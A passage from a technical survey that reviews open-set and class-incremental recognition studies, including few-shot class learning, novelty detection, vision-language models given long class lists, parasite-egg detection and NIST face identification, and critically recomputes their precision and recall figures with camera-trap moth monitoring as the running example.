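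3. It groups the flagged images into clusters and gives each cluster a provisional label and a sphere. If the sphere of a class learned later overlaps a provisional one, OFCL merges the two.

The radius depends largely on the other classes. OFCL takes the distances from the centre to their examples, subtracts the margin and uses a chosen quantile of the result. For example, suppose D's five examples lie within 1 of its centre and the other new species in the round are at least 4 away. With a margin of 0.5 and a quantile near the minimum, the radius would be about 3.5. An example of an unlearned species at a distance of 2 would then count as D. The training loss also penalises large radii, which should reduce this problem, but if the round has few other species, or only very different ones, the method has little information about where D's boundary should be.

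Li and colleagues used the standard few-shot rounds for CUB-200 and miniImageNet, with five examples of each new class. The table shows percent accuracy on the learned classes, averaged over three random orders.

| Round | CUB-200 classes | CUB-200 accuracy | miniImageNet classes | miniImageNet accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 76.7 | 60 | 96.0 |
| 1 | 110 | 81.1 | 65 | 91.7 |
| 2 | 120 | 76.8 | 70 | 89.2 |
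| 3 | 130 | 76.2 | 75 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 140 | 74.8 | 80 | 86.5 |
| 5 | 150 | 72.4 | 85 | 87.2 |
| 6 | 160 | 71.5 | 90 | 87.6 |
| 7 | 170 | 69.2 | 95 | 85.7 |
| 8 | 180 | 70.3 | 100 | 87.1 |
| 9 | 190 | 68.2 | | |
| 10 | 200 | 68.9 | | |

The final CUB-200 accuracy is four points above the best of 15 other methods, and the miniImageNet accuracy is about two points above. But the rise in accuracy in the first CUB-200 round is odd. If accuracy is pooled over all 110 species, recall for the original 100 must have risen from 77 to at least 79 percent, even if the classifier made no mistakes on the ten new ones. Or the figure may be an average over rounds, which gives the ten new species as much weight as the original 100. It would then not be comparable with the other methods' figures. The FeSSSS row, for instance, repeats the pooled accuracies that Ahmad and colleagues published.

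The results of the ablation study, which removes one part of the method at a time, are harder to reconcile with the main results. The complete method's accuracy is 63.8 percent on CUB-200 and 65.2 percent on miniImageNet in the ablation study, but 68.9 and 87.1 percent in the main results.

This matters because Li and colleagues don't report recall separately for the added classes. If accuracy is pooled and recall for the original classes never exceeds its starting value, the main miniImageNet result implies that recall for the added classes is at least 74 percent. Under the same assumptions, the ablation result implies only that it is at least 27 percent. The gain from the tokens is more consistent, since removing them lowers accuracy by about 14 points on both datasets.

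Averaged over all rounds, OFCL's AUC for detecting classes it has not yet learned is 70 percent on CUB-200 and 76 percent on miniImageNet, compared with 61 and 60 percent for the best of eight other detectors. Its average false positive rate is about 70 percent on both datasets. If this is the usual measure, OFCL accepts about 70 percent of images from unlearned classes at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of images from learned ones, so its novel recall is only about 30 percent.

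The comparison may also overstate OFCL's advantage. Two of the other detectors have an AUC below 38 percent on CUB-200, where guessing would give 50 percent. Reversing their scores would raise them above 62 percent and make them the strongest of the eight. Either something went wrong in running them or the features place unlearned birds unusually close to learned ones.

Neither accuracy nor AUC measures whether OFCL's clusters match real species or whether it merges the right clusters. *OpenCML* (Parmar and Thakur, 2025) also combines discovering classes with learning them. It reports a highest average accuracy of 82.5 percent over four iterations and a minimum of 65.9 percent, but these figures don't separate discovery from learning either.

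### Reserving directions for future classes

A network that retrains after every round can learn the features that separate D from E, but its old classes may then move in feature space. *Evolving from Unknown to Known* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents retentive angular representation learning (RARL), which is meant to limit this movement. RARL receives all the training images for each new class, so it is not a few-shot method. It keeps 20 images of each old class.

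RARL fixes all prototypes before training, with the same angle between every pair. In two dimensions, three such prototypes would point 120 degrees apart. Two might represent species A and B, with the third unused until a new species is added. Because the prototypes never move, learning a new species should interfere less with recognizing the old ones.

Yang and colleagues argue that training should ignore the inactive prototypes. If training pushes A and B away from the reserved direction, images of an unlearned species tend to fall in the narrow gap between A and B, where they look like both. Without that push, the images can spread into the wide region opposite A and B, where they are easier to reject and the network has to change less to learn the species.

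RARL adds three further steps:

- It creates artificial classes by giving one image half the weight and sharing the other half among images of the other classes in the batch. Training the real images to stay away from these mixtures leaves clearer margins between classes.
- It adjusts the similarity scores, because each artificial image otherwise gets many signals pushing it away from other classes and only one pulling it towards its own. A related adjustment makes training pay more attention to old classes, which have only 20 images each.
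- It penalises changes between the old network's features and the new ones.

The main measure is the open-set classification rate (OSCR), the probability that a random image from a learned class is classified correctly and also scores higher than a random image from an unlearned class. OSCR therefore can't exceed ordinary accuracy.

The CIFAR-100 test starts with 20 classes. The unknown classes in each step are the ones the classifier learns next, and the setup implies that they come in groups of ten. The table compares RARL with a simpler version that includes all fixed prototypes in training but lacks RARL's other additions.

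| Step | Learned classes | Simpler version, OSCR | RARL, OSCR |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 68.7% | 71.7% |
| 2 | 30 | 37.5% | 53.1% |
| 3 | 40 | 35.2% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 50 | 33.0% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 60 | 29.5% | 48.3% |
| 6 | 70 | 31.9% | 41.3% |
| 7 | 80 | 27.2% | 40.0% |
| 8 | 90 | 27.9% | 37.2% |

Yang and colleagues don't report results separately for the original and added classes, but their other measures help explain the decline. In the main results, accuracy at the last step is 48.5 percent, AUC is 61.7 percent and OSCR is 37.4 percent. Dividing OSCR by accuracy shows that a correctly classified image scores higher than a random image from an unlearned class 77 percent of the time. For misclassified images, the figure is 47 percent, about what guessing would give.

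The averages over all eight steps are almost the same, at 78 and 48 percent. RARL seems to remain about as good at separating the images it classifies correctly from images of unlearned classes. But it classifies fewer images correctly as classes are added, and the misclassified ones are indistinguishable from unknowns.

This may also explain why methods designed to prevent forgetting generally did better than methods designed for a fixed open-set task. LUCIR, a method designed to prevent forgetting, has an average OSCR of 44.6 percent, compared with 36.7 percent for ARPL, the best of the fixed open-set methods.

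The number of updates matters as well as the number of classes. In a second test, the classifier learned 20 classes at a time instead of ten. When it had learned 80 classes, its OSCR was 44.7 percent after three updates, compared with 40.0 percent after six updates in the first test. The unknown classes in the two tests differ, so the comparison is rough.

There is less evidence for the idea about inactive prototypes. In the first step, before any forgetting can occur, OSCR is 68.7 percent with them and 67.8 percent without them. Yang and colleagues describe the version that includes them as the worst in that step, but their table shows otherwise. The large gain in the second step could come from the penalty on changing features, which they introduced at the same point.

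Object detection benchmarks are better at separating results for known and unknown objects. *REAL-OW* (2026), which adds 20 classes in each of four tasks, measures average precision for known objects, recall for unknown ones, and confusion between the two groups. But a user who has to check the objects flagged as unknown would also need the precision for unknown objects.

### CLIP and convolutional networks

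Better features might reduce both forgetting and missed novelties. In *Open Horizons*, the source of the earlier comparison of CLIP and ResNet-50, Bhatti and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. They froze each network, trained a simple classifier on six CIFAR-10 classes and used the other four as unknowns.

Two of the four rejection scores, softmax confidence and the energy score, use the classifier's outputs. The energy score combines the raw class scores without converting them to probabilities. The other two scores use distances, one to class means (Mahalanobis) and one to the five nearest training images. Each cell lists the AUC, then the share of known images kept when the classifier flags 95 percent of unknown ones, both in percent.

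| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax confidence | 60 / 13 | 66 / 15 | 84 / 60 |
| Energy | 65 / 15 | 71 / 16 | 87 / 62 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48 / 5 | 49 / 6 | 88 / 48 |
| Nearest neighbours | 53 / 8 | 51 / 7 | 88 / 62 |

The distance scores are about as good as guessing with the convolutional networks but have the highest AUC with CLIP. A prototype-based classifier also depends on distances, so it probably needs features as good as CLIP's. The earlier caution about CLIP's pre-training applies here too.

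The test has 6,000 known and 4,000 unknown images, making it possible to estimate precision. With the energy score at the same threshold, novel precision is 63 percent for CLIP and 43 percent for ResNet-50. Flagging images at random would give 40 percent.

In a separate experiment, Bhatti and colleagues started with seven classes and added the other three one at a time. They used only ResNet-50, with simplified versions of three published methods. The best method, ConCM, reached an overall accuracy of 72.2 percent with one example per new class, 83.2 with five and 84.7 with ten. If recall for the original classes didn't rise above its initial 94 percent, novel recall was at least 21, 57 and 62 percent, respectively. Most of the gain came from the first five examples. SPPR, the weakest method, lost about a point between five and ten.

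The two experiments can't show a trade-off between rejecting images and adding classes, because no classifier in them does both. The experiments also start from different numbers of classes, and the second doesn't test CLIP. Bhatti and colleagues, who did the work as a course project, list combining the two tasks as future work.

### Vision-language models with growing lists

A user can add a class to a large vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, by typing the class's name into the prompt or supplying an example image. The model may already recognize classes that aren't in the prompt, so *What Remains OOD?* (2026) defines unknown concepts separately for each model. A concept is unknown to a model if the match between an image and the concept's name doesn't exceed that model's recognition threshold. A moth that is absent from the original training list may therefore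 be known to one model and unknown to another.

Accuracy can fall steeply as the list of class names grows. In *Divide-and-Conquer Inference for Large-Scale Visual Recognition with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models between 10 and 1,000 ImageNet class names. Llama 3.2-11B's accuracy fell from 88.6 percent with 20 names to 0.5 percent with 1,000. This was an extreme case. With all 1,000 names, GPT-4.1 was still 63 percent accurate and Qwen3-VL-Plus 71 percent.

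Ye and colleagues address this by splitting the list of class names into groups. The model picks the best name from each group or answers "None", and the chosen names go through further rounds until one remains. The table shows accuracy with about 21,000 class names.

| Model | All names at once | Groups of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.4% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 10.6% | 42.2% |
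| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.2% | 37.9% |

The same model does better on the same task with shorter lists, so part of the decline comes from the length of the prompt. Ye and colleagues attribute this to attention, the mechanism with which the model weighs parts of its input, being spread too thinly over the names. Their proof that the error approaches 100 percent assumes that no name can receive much more attention than the others, which might well be false for a good model. The remaining errors could come from more competition between similar classes, as with any classifier. The newest models may also handle long lists better.

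Every test image belongs to a listed class and the prompt discourages answering "None", so offering that answer does not test open-set recognition. Splitting the list could be harmful when a moth is unlisted. With 21,000 names in groups of 100, the model answers 210 questions. If it wrongly picked a name 1 percent of the time, independently in each group, at least one wrong name would reach the next round 88 percent of the time.

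In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of list length. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o chose the right name 99.6 percent of the time when the list also had three random alternatives. Accuracy was 90.7 percent when the alternatives were easily confused classes and 74.7 percent with all 1,000 names. A moth classifier could therefore score far higher when tested on a few unrelated species than with a full regional list.

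Their study also contains an accidental test of rejection. When the team relabelled 31,250 ImageNet images, 1,345 showed none of the listed classes. The models were told to choose from the list but sometimes gave another name. GPT-4o did so for 16.4 percent of the unlisted images and 5.3 percent of all images.

If an answer outside the list counted as a flag for a novel class, GPT-4o's novel recall would be 16 percent and its novel precision about 13 percent. For LLaVA-OneVision, which answers outside the list more often, recall would be 43 percent and precision 7 percent. These figures probably understate what the models could do if the prompt allowed them to reject an image. Kisel and colleagues use a text-matching step to convert such answers to the nearest listed name. This raises GPT-4o's accuracy by one point, but it would remove the flag that alerts a reviewer to an unlisted moth.

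Example images can replace names when a species has no name yet. Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose, Compare, and Decide*, give a model the new photograph with one labelled example at a time and ask whether both belong to the same class. The strength of the model's "Yes" is the score, and the class with the highest average score is chosen. This outperforms putting all the examples into one prompt, even when the classes have numbers instead of names.

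Adding a class this way needs no training and leaves the scores of the old classes unchanged, so it can't improve their recall. Each added class requires more comparisons, and 100 species with five examples each would take 500 per photograph. The method always chooses one of the available classes, although a threshold on the "Yes" score would be an obvious way to let it reject photographs of unknown classes.

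The team also found that most of the models they tested were nearly perfect on standard few-shot datasets without any examples, and often did worse with one example. Such datasets can no longer measure how well these models learn a new class, so the team added six less familiar datasets, including flying insects and Egyptian hieroglyphs. The models did poorly on these without examples and improved clearly with one.

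## Evidence on scarce labels, rare novelties and long class lists

Most of the tests so far supplied correct labels for new classes, included plenty of novel items and kept the class list fairly short. A deployed camera trap may have none of these advantages. Experts have little time to label images, an unlisted species may appear only a few times a year, and a regional checklist can include several hundred species. Several studies remove one or more of these advantages. All of them are tests rather than records of a system in use, although the parasite-egg and face tests use images collected in the field.

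### CONCLAD labels most new items itself

Rios, Ndiour and colleagues (2024), in *CONCLAD*, describe a detector that asks an expert about roughly 1 percent of incoming items and gives many others a label without asking. It works on a mixed pool of old and new classes:

1. A frozen, pre-trained network turns each item into features. For every old class, CONCLAD stores the main directions in which the features of that class vary.
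2. It tries to rebuild a new item's features from those directions alone. The part it can't rebuild is the reconstruction error, which is usually large if the item belongs to another class.
3. An expert labels a few of the items that have a large error for every old class. This reveals some of the new classes.
4. CONCLAD computes the main directions of each new class and trains a small classifier to tell the new classes apart. Every remaining item $x$ then gets the score

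$$S(x) = \frac{\min_j E_j(x)}{E_m(x)}$$

where $E_j$ is the error for old class $j$ and $m$ is the new class that the small classifier picks.

5. Among items whose score exceeds a threshold, the top 20 percent receive the label $m$ automatically. The expert labels items whose scores are close to the threshold.
6. CONCLAD adds both kinds of labels to its training data and repeats steps 4 and 5 until no item exceeds the threshold.

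If a moth photograph has an error of 6 for the closest old species and 2 for the new one, its score is the first error divided by the second, or 3, and it is probably novel. With errors of 1 and 5, the score is 0.2 and the moth is probably an old species. With errors of 3 and 3, the score is 1 and asking the expert makes sense. A blurred photograph of a listed moth may have a large error for every old species, but its error for the new species is probably large too, which lowers the score. A detector that only measures distance from the old classes can't make this correction.

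However, the error ignores how far an item lies along a class's main directions. If species A varies only along a horizontal line, a photograph far along that line has zero error. The accepted region is therefore unbounded in that direction, like the slab in the 1-vs-Set machine.

Rios and colleagues tested CONCLAD on benchmark pools in which one item in three was novel. The table shows the average AUC (%) for detecting novel classes when they removed or changed parts of the method.

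| Version | ImageNet-21K | Plants | EuroSAT | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 96.0 | 73.6 | 99.3 | 80.6 |
| Expert labels the most novel-looking items | 89.5 | 71.0 | 97.6 | 81.9 |
| Expert labels random items | 88.7 | 65.9 | 98.9 | 80.4 |
| One pass instead of repeated ones | 89.5 | 68.2 | 80.5 | 66.4 |
| No automatic labels | 77.2 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 64.1 |

The automatic labels matter most, which makes sense because the expert labels so few items. In a pool of 5,000 photographs, a budget of 0.625 percent allows about 31 expert labels, or six for each of five new species. Repeating the procedure also helps a lot, probably because labeling only the most confidently classified items in each pass reduces the influence of early mistakes.

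Plants is the dataset most like moth monitoring, because its classes are species, and its AUC is only 74 percent. Rios and colleagues don't report any of the four measures, but novel precision can be roughly estimated from the AUC. If the scores of old and new items followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged half of the new items would also flag about 19 percent of the old ones. Novel precision would then be 57 percent in their pools and 12 percent if only one item in 20 were novel.

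### How a mixed cluster becomes a poor class

CONCLAD's predecessor, incDFM, treats everything it flags in one step as a single new class. Rios and colleagues report that it worked reasonably well with one new class per step and worse with more. Clustering the flagged items first is an obvious improvement, but a cluster can also mix classes.

For example, take the 60 flagged photographs from the first confusion table. They include ten false alarms each from species A and B, and suppose that the 40 novel ones show species C (25) and D (15). A clustering program might divide them like this:

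| Cluster | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 8 | 35 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 25 |

If cluster 1 becomes class C and cluster 2 becomes class D, only 57 percent of the training photographs for C show C, and 28 percent of those for D show D. A classifier that learned these two groups perfectly would have about these levels of precision on a similar stream. Treating all 60 photographs as class C would give 42 percent precision for C.

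Precision also depends on the base rate. If C and D became five times rarer while A stayed as common, the photographs resembling cluster 1 would consist of seven of A for every four of C and 1.6 of D, and precision for C would fall to 32 percent.

Learning from a mixed cluster also affects later rounds. The classifier now labels photographs of D that resemble cluster 1 as C and stops flagging them, so nobody can discover D from those photographs. This couldn't happen in NoveltyTask, where a perfect labeller removed the false alarms.

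If an expert looked at five random photographs from cluster 1, the chance that all five showed C would be about 5 percent, so the expert would almost certainly notice the mixture. Separating the mixed classes would take more work, but much less than labelling the whole stream.

### Few-shot novel category discovery

Li, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Few-shot Novel Category Discovery*, study clustering when a few classes have one or five labelled images each and the new classes have none. The program must assign each image of a labelled class to that class and group the rest by class. It uses a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained on other classes from the same dataset.

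Semi-supervised hierarchical clustering (SHC), one of the two proposed clustering methods, starts with every image and every prototype as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It stops when a merge would join the prototypes of two labelled classes, because the clusters have then become too broad. Each cluster with a prototype gets that prototype's class label, clusters without one become new classes if they are large enough, and the remaining images join the nearest cluster.

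Uncertainty-aware K-means clustering (UKC) instead starts with as many clusters as there are labelled classes and splits any cluster that contains several prototypes or is much larger than average. In one test, the best size cutoff for splitting was 1.4 times the average.

The size rule suits the experiments, which have 15 unlabelled images of every class, but it could do badly on moths. Suppose a stream has 100 photographs of species A and five each of four other species, and the program starts with five perfect clusters. The average cluster has 24 photographs, so the program splits A's cluster. If every split produces two equal halves, it keeps splitting until A's photographs are spread across eight clusters of 12 or 13. Only one of these can contain A's prototype, so the other seven would look like new species.

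The table shows accuracy on bird species with five labelled images per labelled species, in percent.

| Labelled species | New species | SHC: labelled | SHC: new | UKC: labelled | UKC: new |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 5 | 94.5 | 52.6 | 92.5 | 79.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 91.9 | 42.5 | 86.5 | 54.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 86.5 | 45.7 | 75.3 | 66.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 84.1 | 40.0 | 55.8 | 48.6 |

Li, Wang and Zhang conclude that accuracy on the labelled classes stays at a "commendable level" as new classes are added. That is fair for SHC, but UKC's accuracy on these classes drops from 75 to 56 percent when the number of new bird species doubles from 20 to 40. UKC is still slightly more accurate than SHC overall, because four out of five images in that test show new species. In a stream with mostly labelled species, SHC would be a much better choice.

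Accuracy on labelled classes is recall for known classes. The figure for new classes is a more generous kind of recall, because the scoring matches clusters to classes in whatever way gives the highest score. The scoring also leaves out images of labelled classes, so a cluster can score well even if many of those images were wrongly assigned to it. Li, Wang and Zhang themselves describe some of the performance as inflated and suggest a different way of matching.

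They don't report precision, which could be low for the labelled species. With ten labelled and 40 new species, UKC classifies about 84 of the 150 images of labelled species correctly and misplaces about 308 of the 600 images of new ones. If it assigned a third of those misplaced images to labelled species, precision for the labelled species would be at most 45 percent.

Clustering also needs several images of each class to work well, which is another reason to let photographs accumulate first. UKC recognised 30 percent of the images from labelled aircraft models when each class had only one unlabelled image, and 57 percent when each had 15. With much larger numbers of CIFAR-100 images, its accuracy on new classes rose from 78 to 86 percent.

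Pre-training matters even more. With a ResNet-50, it raised UKC's accuracy on new classes from about 17 percent to between 72 and 75 percent on two datasets. (The table with these results seems to have the wrong dataset names, because several of its rows repeat figures given elsewhere for other datasets. The gain is similar for both, so the error makes little difference.)

### OpenHAIV joins detection, clustering and learning

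A complete system has to run all three stages in sequence. In *OpenHAIV*, Xiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide software that detects possible novelties, clusters them with a method such as K-means and trains the classifier further on the result. They tested it on a benchmark of 157,674 satellite and aerial images in 189 classes. The classifier first learned 94 classes from labelled images, then received unlabelled images of known and new classes and had to learn the other 95.

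Accuracy was 91.3 percent before the new classes arrived. The table shows accuracy over all 189 classes afterwards, for three detection scores and three learning methods. LwF and EWC limit how much the classifier changes, and iCaRL also replays stored examples.

| Detection score | LwF | EWC | iCaRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax confidence | 42.1% | 28.9% | 50.3% |
| Largest raw class score | 44.1% | 29.8% | 51.3% |
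| ViM | 43.5% | 31.3% | 33.8% |

If each class has the same number of test images, a classifier that kept its original accuracy on the 94 known classes and learned none of the 95 new ones would score 91.3 × 94/189, or 45.4 percent. Seven of the nine combinations score lower than this, and the best scores only six points higher.

Xiang and colleagues blame noise in the new classes. The detection results support this explanation. With the largest raw class score, they report 90.6 percent accuracy on known classes and 63.9 percent on new ones. If these figures mean the share of known images accepted and the share of new images flagged, over a third of the new images never reach the clustering stage, which adds errors of its own. Known images would make up about 13 percent of the flagged images if both groups were equally common, and 57 percent if only one image in ten were new.

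A few correct labels might help more than many automatic ones. In a separate test on the same dataset, the few-shot method SAVC reached 66.6 percent accuracy over all 189 classes, using five correctly labelled images for each new class. That test started with 109 known classes instead of 94, and the methods differ, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, the 15-point gap suggests that a developer should try to get at least a handful of correct labels per class.

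Xiang and colleagues report only accuracy and AUC for these tests. ViM has a higher AUC than the largest raw class score on standard images, but much lower final accuracy with iCaRL.

A change in the images can be as damaging as missing labels. When the known classes appeared in a different kind of aerial image, ViM's AUC for separating them from similar new classes fell from 90 to 51 percent, about the same as guessing. A new lamp or lens on a camera trap might cause a milder version of this problem. CONCLAD doesn't address it either, because Rios and colleagues assume that images of old classes don't change in appearance.

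### One new moth species among many known ones

In *Few-Shot Learning with Novelty Detection*, Bjerge, Bodesheim and Karstoft (2024) tested how well a classifier detects a single new species among similar known ones. They used EU Moths, a curated collection of 2,205 photographs of 200 Central European species, or about 11 per species. The photographs did not come from a camera trap.

They trained a prototype-based network on 100 of the species, used 50 others to set the rejection threshold, and tested on the remaining 50. In each test, between five and 40 species had one or five labelled photographs each, and one further species was novel. The classifier measured the cosine similarity between a photograph and each prototype, and flagged the photograph if the highest similarity was below the threshold.

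To choose the threshold, Bjerge and colleagues collected two groups of similarities: those between a photograph and the prototype of its own species, and those between a photograph and the other prototypes. They fitted a bell curve to each group. With $K$ known and $M$ novel species, the threshold is the similarity $s$ at which

$$K\,p(s \mid \text{own species}) = M\,p(s \mid \text{other species})$$

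So with one novel species and five known ones, the second curve must be five times as high as the first before the classifier flags a photograph, and with 40 known species it must be 40 times as high. This avoids many false alarms but makes a rare species harder to flag.

The paper reports overall accuracy, as well as precision and recall for the novel species. If every species has the same number of test photographs, precision and recall for the known species can be calculated from these figures. The table shows all four precision and recall measures.

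| Known species | Labelled photographs of each | Known precision | Known recall | Novel precision | Novel recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 5 | 94% | 96% | 89% | 77% |
| 20 | 5 | 90% | 92% | 65% | 44% |
| 40 | 5 | 87% | 88% | 49% | 32% |
| 5 | 1 | 95% | 73% | 44% | 95% |
| 20 | 1 | 85% | 70% | 18% | 82% |
| 40 | 1 | 77% | 65% | 10% | 76% |

With five photographs per species, increasing the number of listed species from five to 40 lowers precision and recall by seven or eight points for known species and by at least 40 points for novel ones. Someone who checked only the listed species would think that the classifier still worked well.

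The lower base rate explains the whole drop in novel precision. Novel moths fall from one in six photographs to one in 41, which would reduce precision from 89 to about 50 percent if error rates stayed the same. The false-alarm rate improves, from about 1.9 to 0.8 percent, because the rule for flagging moths as novel is stricter. That rule also misses more novel moths, which lowers novel recall.

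A longer list also offers more chances of an accidental match. If a novel photograph had a 3 percent chance of exceeding the threshold for any given prototype, independently of the others, it would match at least one of five prototypes 14 percent of the time. With 40 prototypes, this rises to 70 percent. The threshold calculation doesn't account for this increase, because it uses the similarities to all the other prototypes, while the decision depends only on the highest one.

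With only one photograph per species, the classifier makes the opposite error and flags far too many photographs. With 40 known species, it flags 76 percent of the novel moths, but an expert would have to check about ten flagged photographs to find each one. This is probably because one-shot prototypes lie further from other photographs of their own species.

Bjerge and colleagues knew the number of novel species in each test and used it to set the threshold. They acknowledge that this is difficult in practice and suggest starting with $M = K$, then estimating the ratio from a sample. Their results changed noticeably when the assumed ratio was far from the true one. Since the base rate of unlisted moths probably varies with the season, a threshold based on one sample could be wrong a few months later.

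In the experiments, training on moths with one setting of the training method raised novel precision from 39 to 84 percent and novel recall from 25 to 81 percent, compared with the same network trained only on ImageNet. The gain may be smaller for insects that look less like the 100 training species.

### Parasite eggs from clinical samples

A veterinary laboratory that examines animal faeces for parasites faces a similar problem. Most eggs belong to familiar types, and a few are rare or new to the laboratory. In *FSP-DETR*, Trehan, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) ran their experiments on field data. They collected images of 3,001 eggs from 704 clinical samples, which a parasitologist labelled. They treated 15 egg types as known and five as new, with five labelled eggs of each.

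The program has to both find and name the eggs in a microscope image. FSP-DETR first looks for anything that resembles an egg, then compares each candidate with the class prototypes and a background prototype. Adding an egg type requires only another prototype.

The usual scores for this task are average precision, which combines precision over a range of confidence cutoffs, and average recall. Both require the predicted box to overlap the true one closely, and both are calculated over several overlap thresholds. They are much stricter than the precision and recall of a classifier that receives one egg at a time, so the figures aren't comparable with those for moths.

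To reject new egg types, FSP-DETR adds an "unknown" prototype, which is the average of the other prototypes. Its average recall for the new eggs was 74 percent, but its average precision was only 2 percent. Trehan and colleagues call this precision "competitive", and it is no worse than that of the other methods they tested, but it would still give a laboratory far too many false alarms.

The geometry of an average helps explain this result. For any item $x$ and prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_C$ with average $\bar p$,

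$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \|x-p_j\|^2 = \|x-\bar p\|^2 + \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \|p_j-\bar p\|^2$$

The average prototype is therefore always closer to an item than the class prototypes are on average. A known egg gets its correct name only if it lies much closer to its own prototype than to the others. With prototypes made from five eggs, many known eggs probably don't meet this condition.

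Rao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Class Geometry as Supervision for Sample-Efficient Open-World Detection*, tried to improve the arrangement of the prototypes on the same eggs. They first measured how different each pair of classes looks, pixel by pixel. During training, they then added a penalty

$$L = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} (\hat G_{ij} - \hat D_{ij})^2$$

where $P$ is the set of class pairs, $\hat G_{ij}$ is the distance between prototypes $i$ and $j$, and $\hat D_{ij}$ is the measured difference, both rescaled to be comparable. The penalty keeps similar-looking types close together and different-looking types apart, so a new type should end up near its relatives. They reject an egg by a threshold on its distance to the nearest prototype instead of using an average prototype.

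The table shows how average precision (AP) and average recall (AR), both in percent, changed when the list grew from 15 to 20 egg types.

| Scored on | FSP-DETR, AP | FSP-DETR, AR | With class geometry, AP | With class geometry, AR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 known types, before the addition | 6.6 | 17.1 | 7.6 | – |
| 15 known types, after the addition | 5.7 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 12.6 |
| 5 new types, competing only with one another | 6.3 | 25.9 | 15.6 | 37.3 |
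| 5 new types, competing with all 20 | 5.7 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 32.5 |

The class-geometry penalty more than doubles average precision for the new types. It also gives better results on the known types, but it doesn't seem to reduce the loss they suffer when new types are added. Average precision on known types falls by about 0.9 points with or without the penalty, if the two experiments are otherwise the same. For plain FSP-DETR, average recall on known types falls by about a third, so adding five prototypes can substantially worsen performance on the original classes even without retraining the network.

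The new types also probably don't benefit from being placed near related types. Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment after randomly shuffling the measured differences between classes. When the new types were the only possible labels, average precision was 16.6 percent with the shuffled differences and 15.6 percent with the real ones. The penalty may help just by spreading the prototypes out. For known types, the real differences did slightly better, at 7.6 percent compared with 7.1.

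Their experiment on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, had four tasks. In the second, retraining only the last part of an existing detector with the penalty raised recall for unknown objects from 6.2 to 9.1 percent, but average precision for known objects fell from 42.9 to 35.6 percent.

### Face identification with millions of people

Face identification has by far the longest class lists. Each person in the database, called a gallery, is a class, often with only one or a few photographs. Adding a person usually means storing the features of another photograph, much like adding a one-shot prototype. Someone who isn't in the gallery corresponds to a novel moth.

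The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition programs for this task. In a 2018 report, NIST described tests on more than 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people, or about two photographs per person. The tests in its 2014 report used a gallery of 1.6 million. Current tests use field data, including mugshots and border photographs, but they don't track any police or border system in use.

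NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) uses two error rates:

- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that wrongly return someone. One minus this rate is novel recall.
- The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person. One minus this rate is known recall.

Both rates depend on the score threshold and the size of the gallery. Slides by Grother, of NIST, describe two ways to use the threshold. An investigator can set it to zero and review a ranked list of candidates. The program always returns candidates in this case, like a classifier without a reject option, and the investigator must reject the wrong ones. An automated system needs a high threshold because nobody checks the list.

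False matches become more likely as the gallery grows. If each comparison with a different person has a probability $f$ of a false match, independently of the others, then a search among $N$ people returns at least one false match with probability

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of a gallery of 12 million would return 12 false matches on average. ROC, a face recognition company, argues in its slides that this rate may no longer be a suitable standard even for comparing one pair of photographs at a time.

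According to the slides, the error rates on NIST's mugshot leaderboard are miss rates at a false positive rate of 0.3 percent. By the formula above, keeping to that false positive rate in a gallery of 12 million people requires a false match rate of about one in four billion per comparison. At the same threshold, the false positive rate would be about 0.04 percent in a gallery of 1.6 million and 3 percent in one of 120 million. An operator can raise the threshold to compensate for a larger gallery, but the program then misses more people who are in the gallery.

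The best programs miss very few. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* (2025) reports an error rate of 0.07 percent for NEC's program on mugshots with 12 million people enrolled. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its program ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot tests, including the one with 12 million people, and that its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 submission.

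A long class list doesn't rule out high accuracy, even with very few images per class. But mugshots are an unusually favourable case. They show the same kind of object in a similar pose, and developers can train a network specifically to tell people apart, while nobody has comparable training data for undescribed moths.

Precision can be low even at these error rates if few searches are for people in the gallery. If NEC's 0.07 percent miss rate also applies at a false positive rate of 0.3 percent, known recall is 99.93 percent and novel recall is 99.7 percent. About 99.7 percent of the returned matches are then correct when half of the searches are for people in the gallery, but only about 25 percent are correct when one search in 1,000 is. An airport that checks every passenger against a list of wanted people could be much closer to the second case.

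### What a field record would require

None of the studies described so far follows a deployed classifier and reports all four measures over time. Novel precision would be fairly easy to track, because an expert who reviews the flagged photographs sees which ones are false alarms. The other three measures depend on mistakes that nobody normally looks for, such as a novel moth that the classifier confidently labeled as a listed species.

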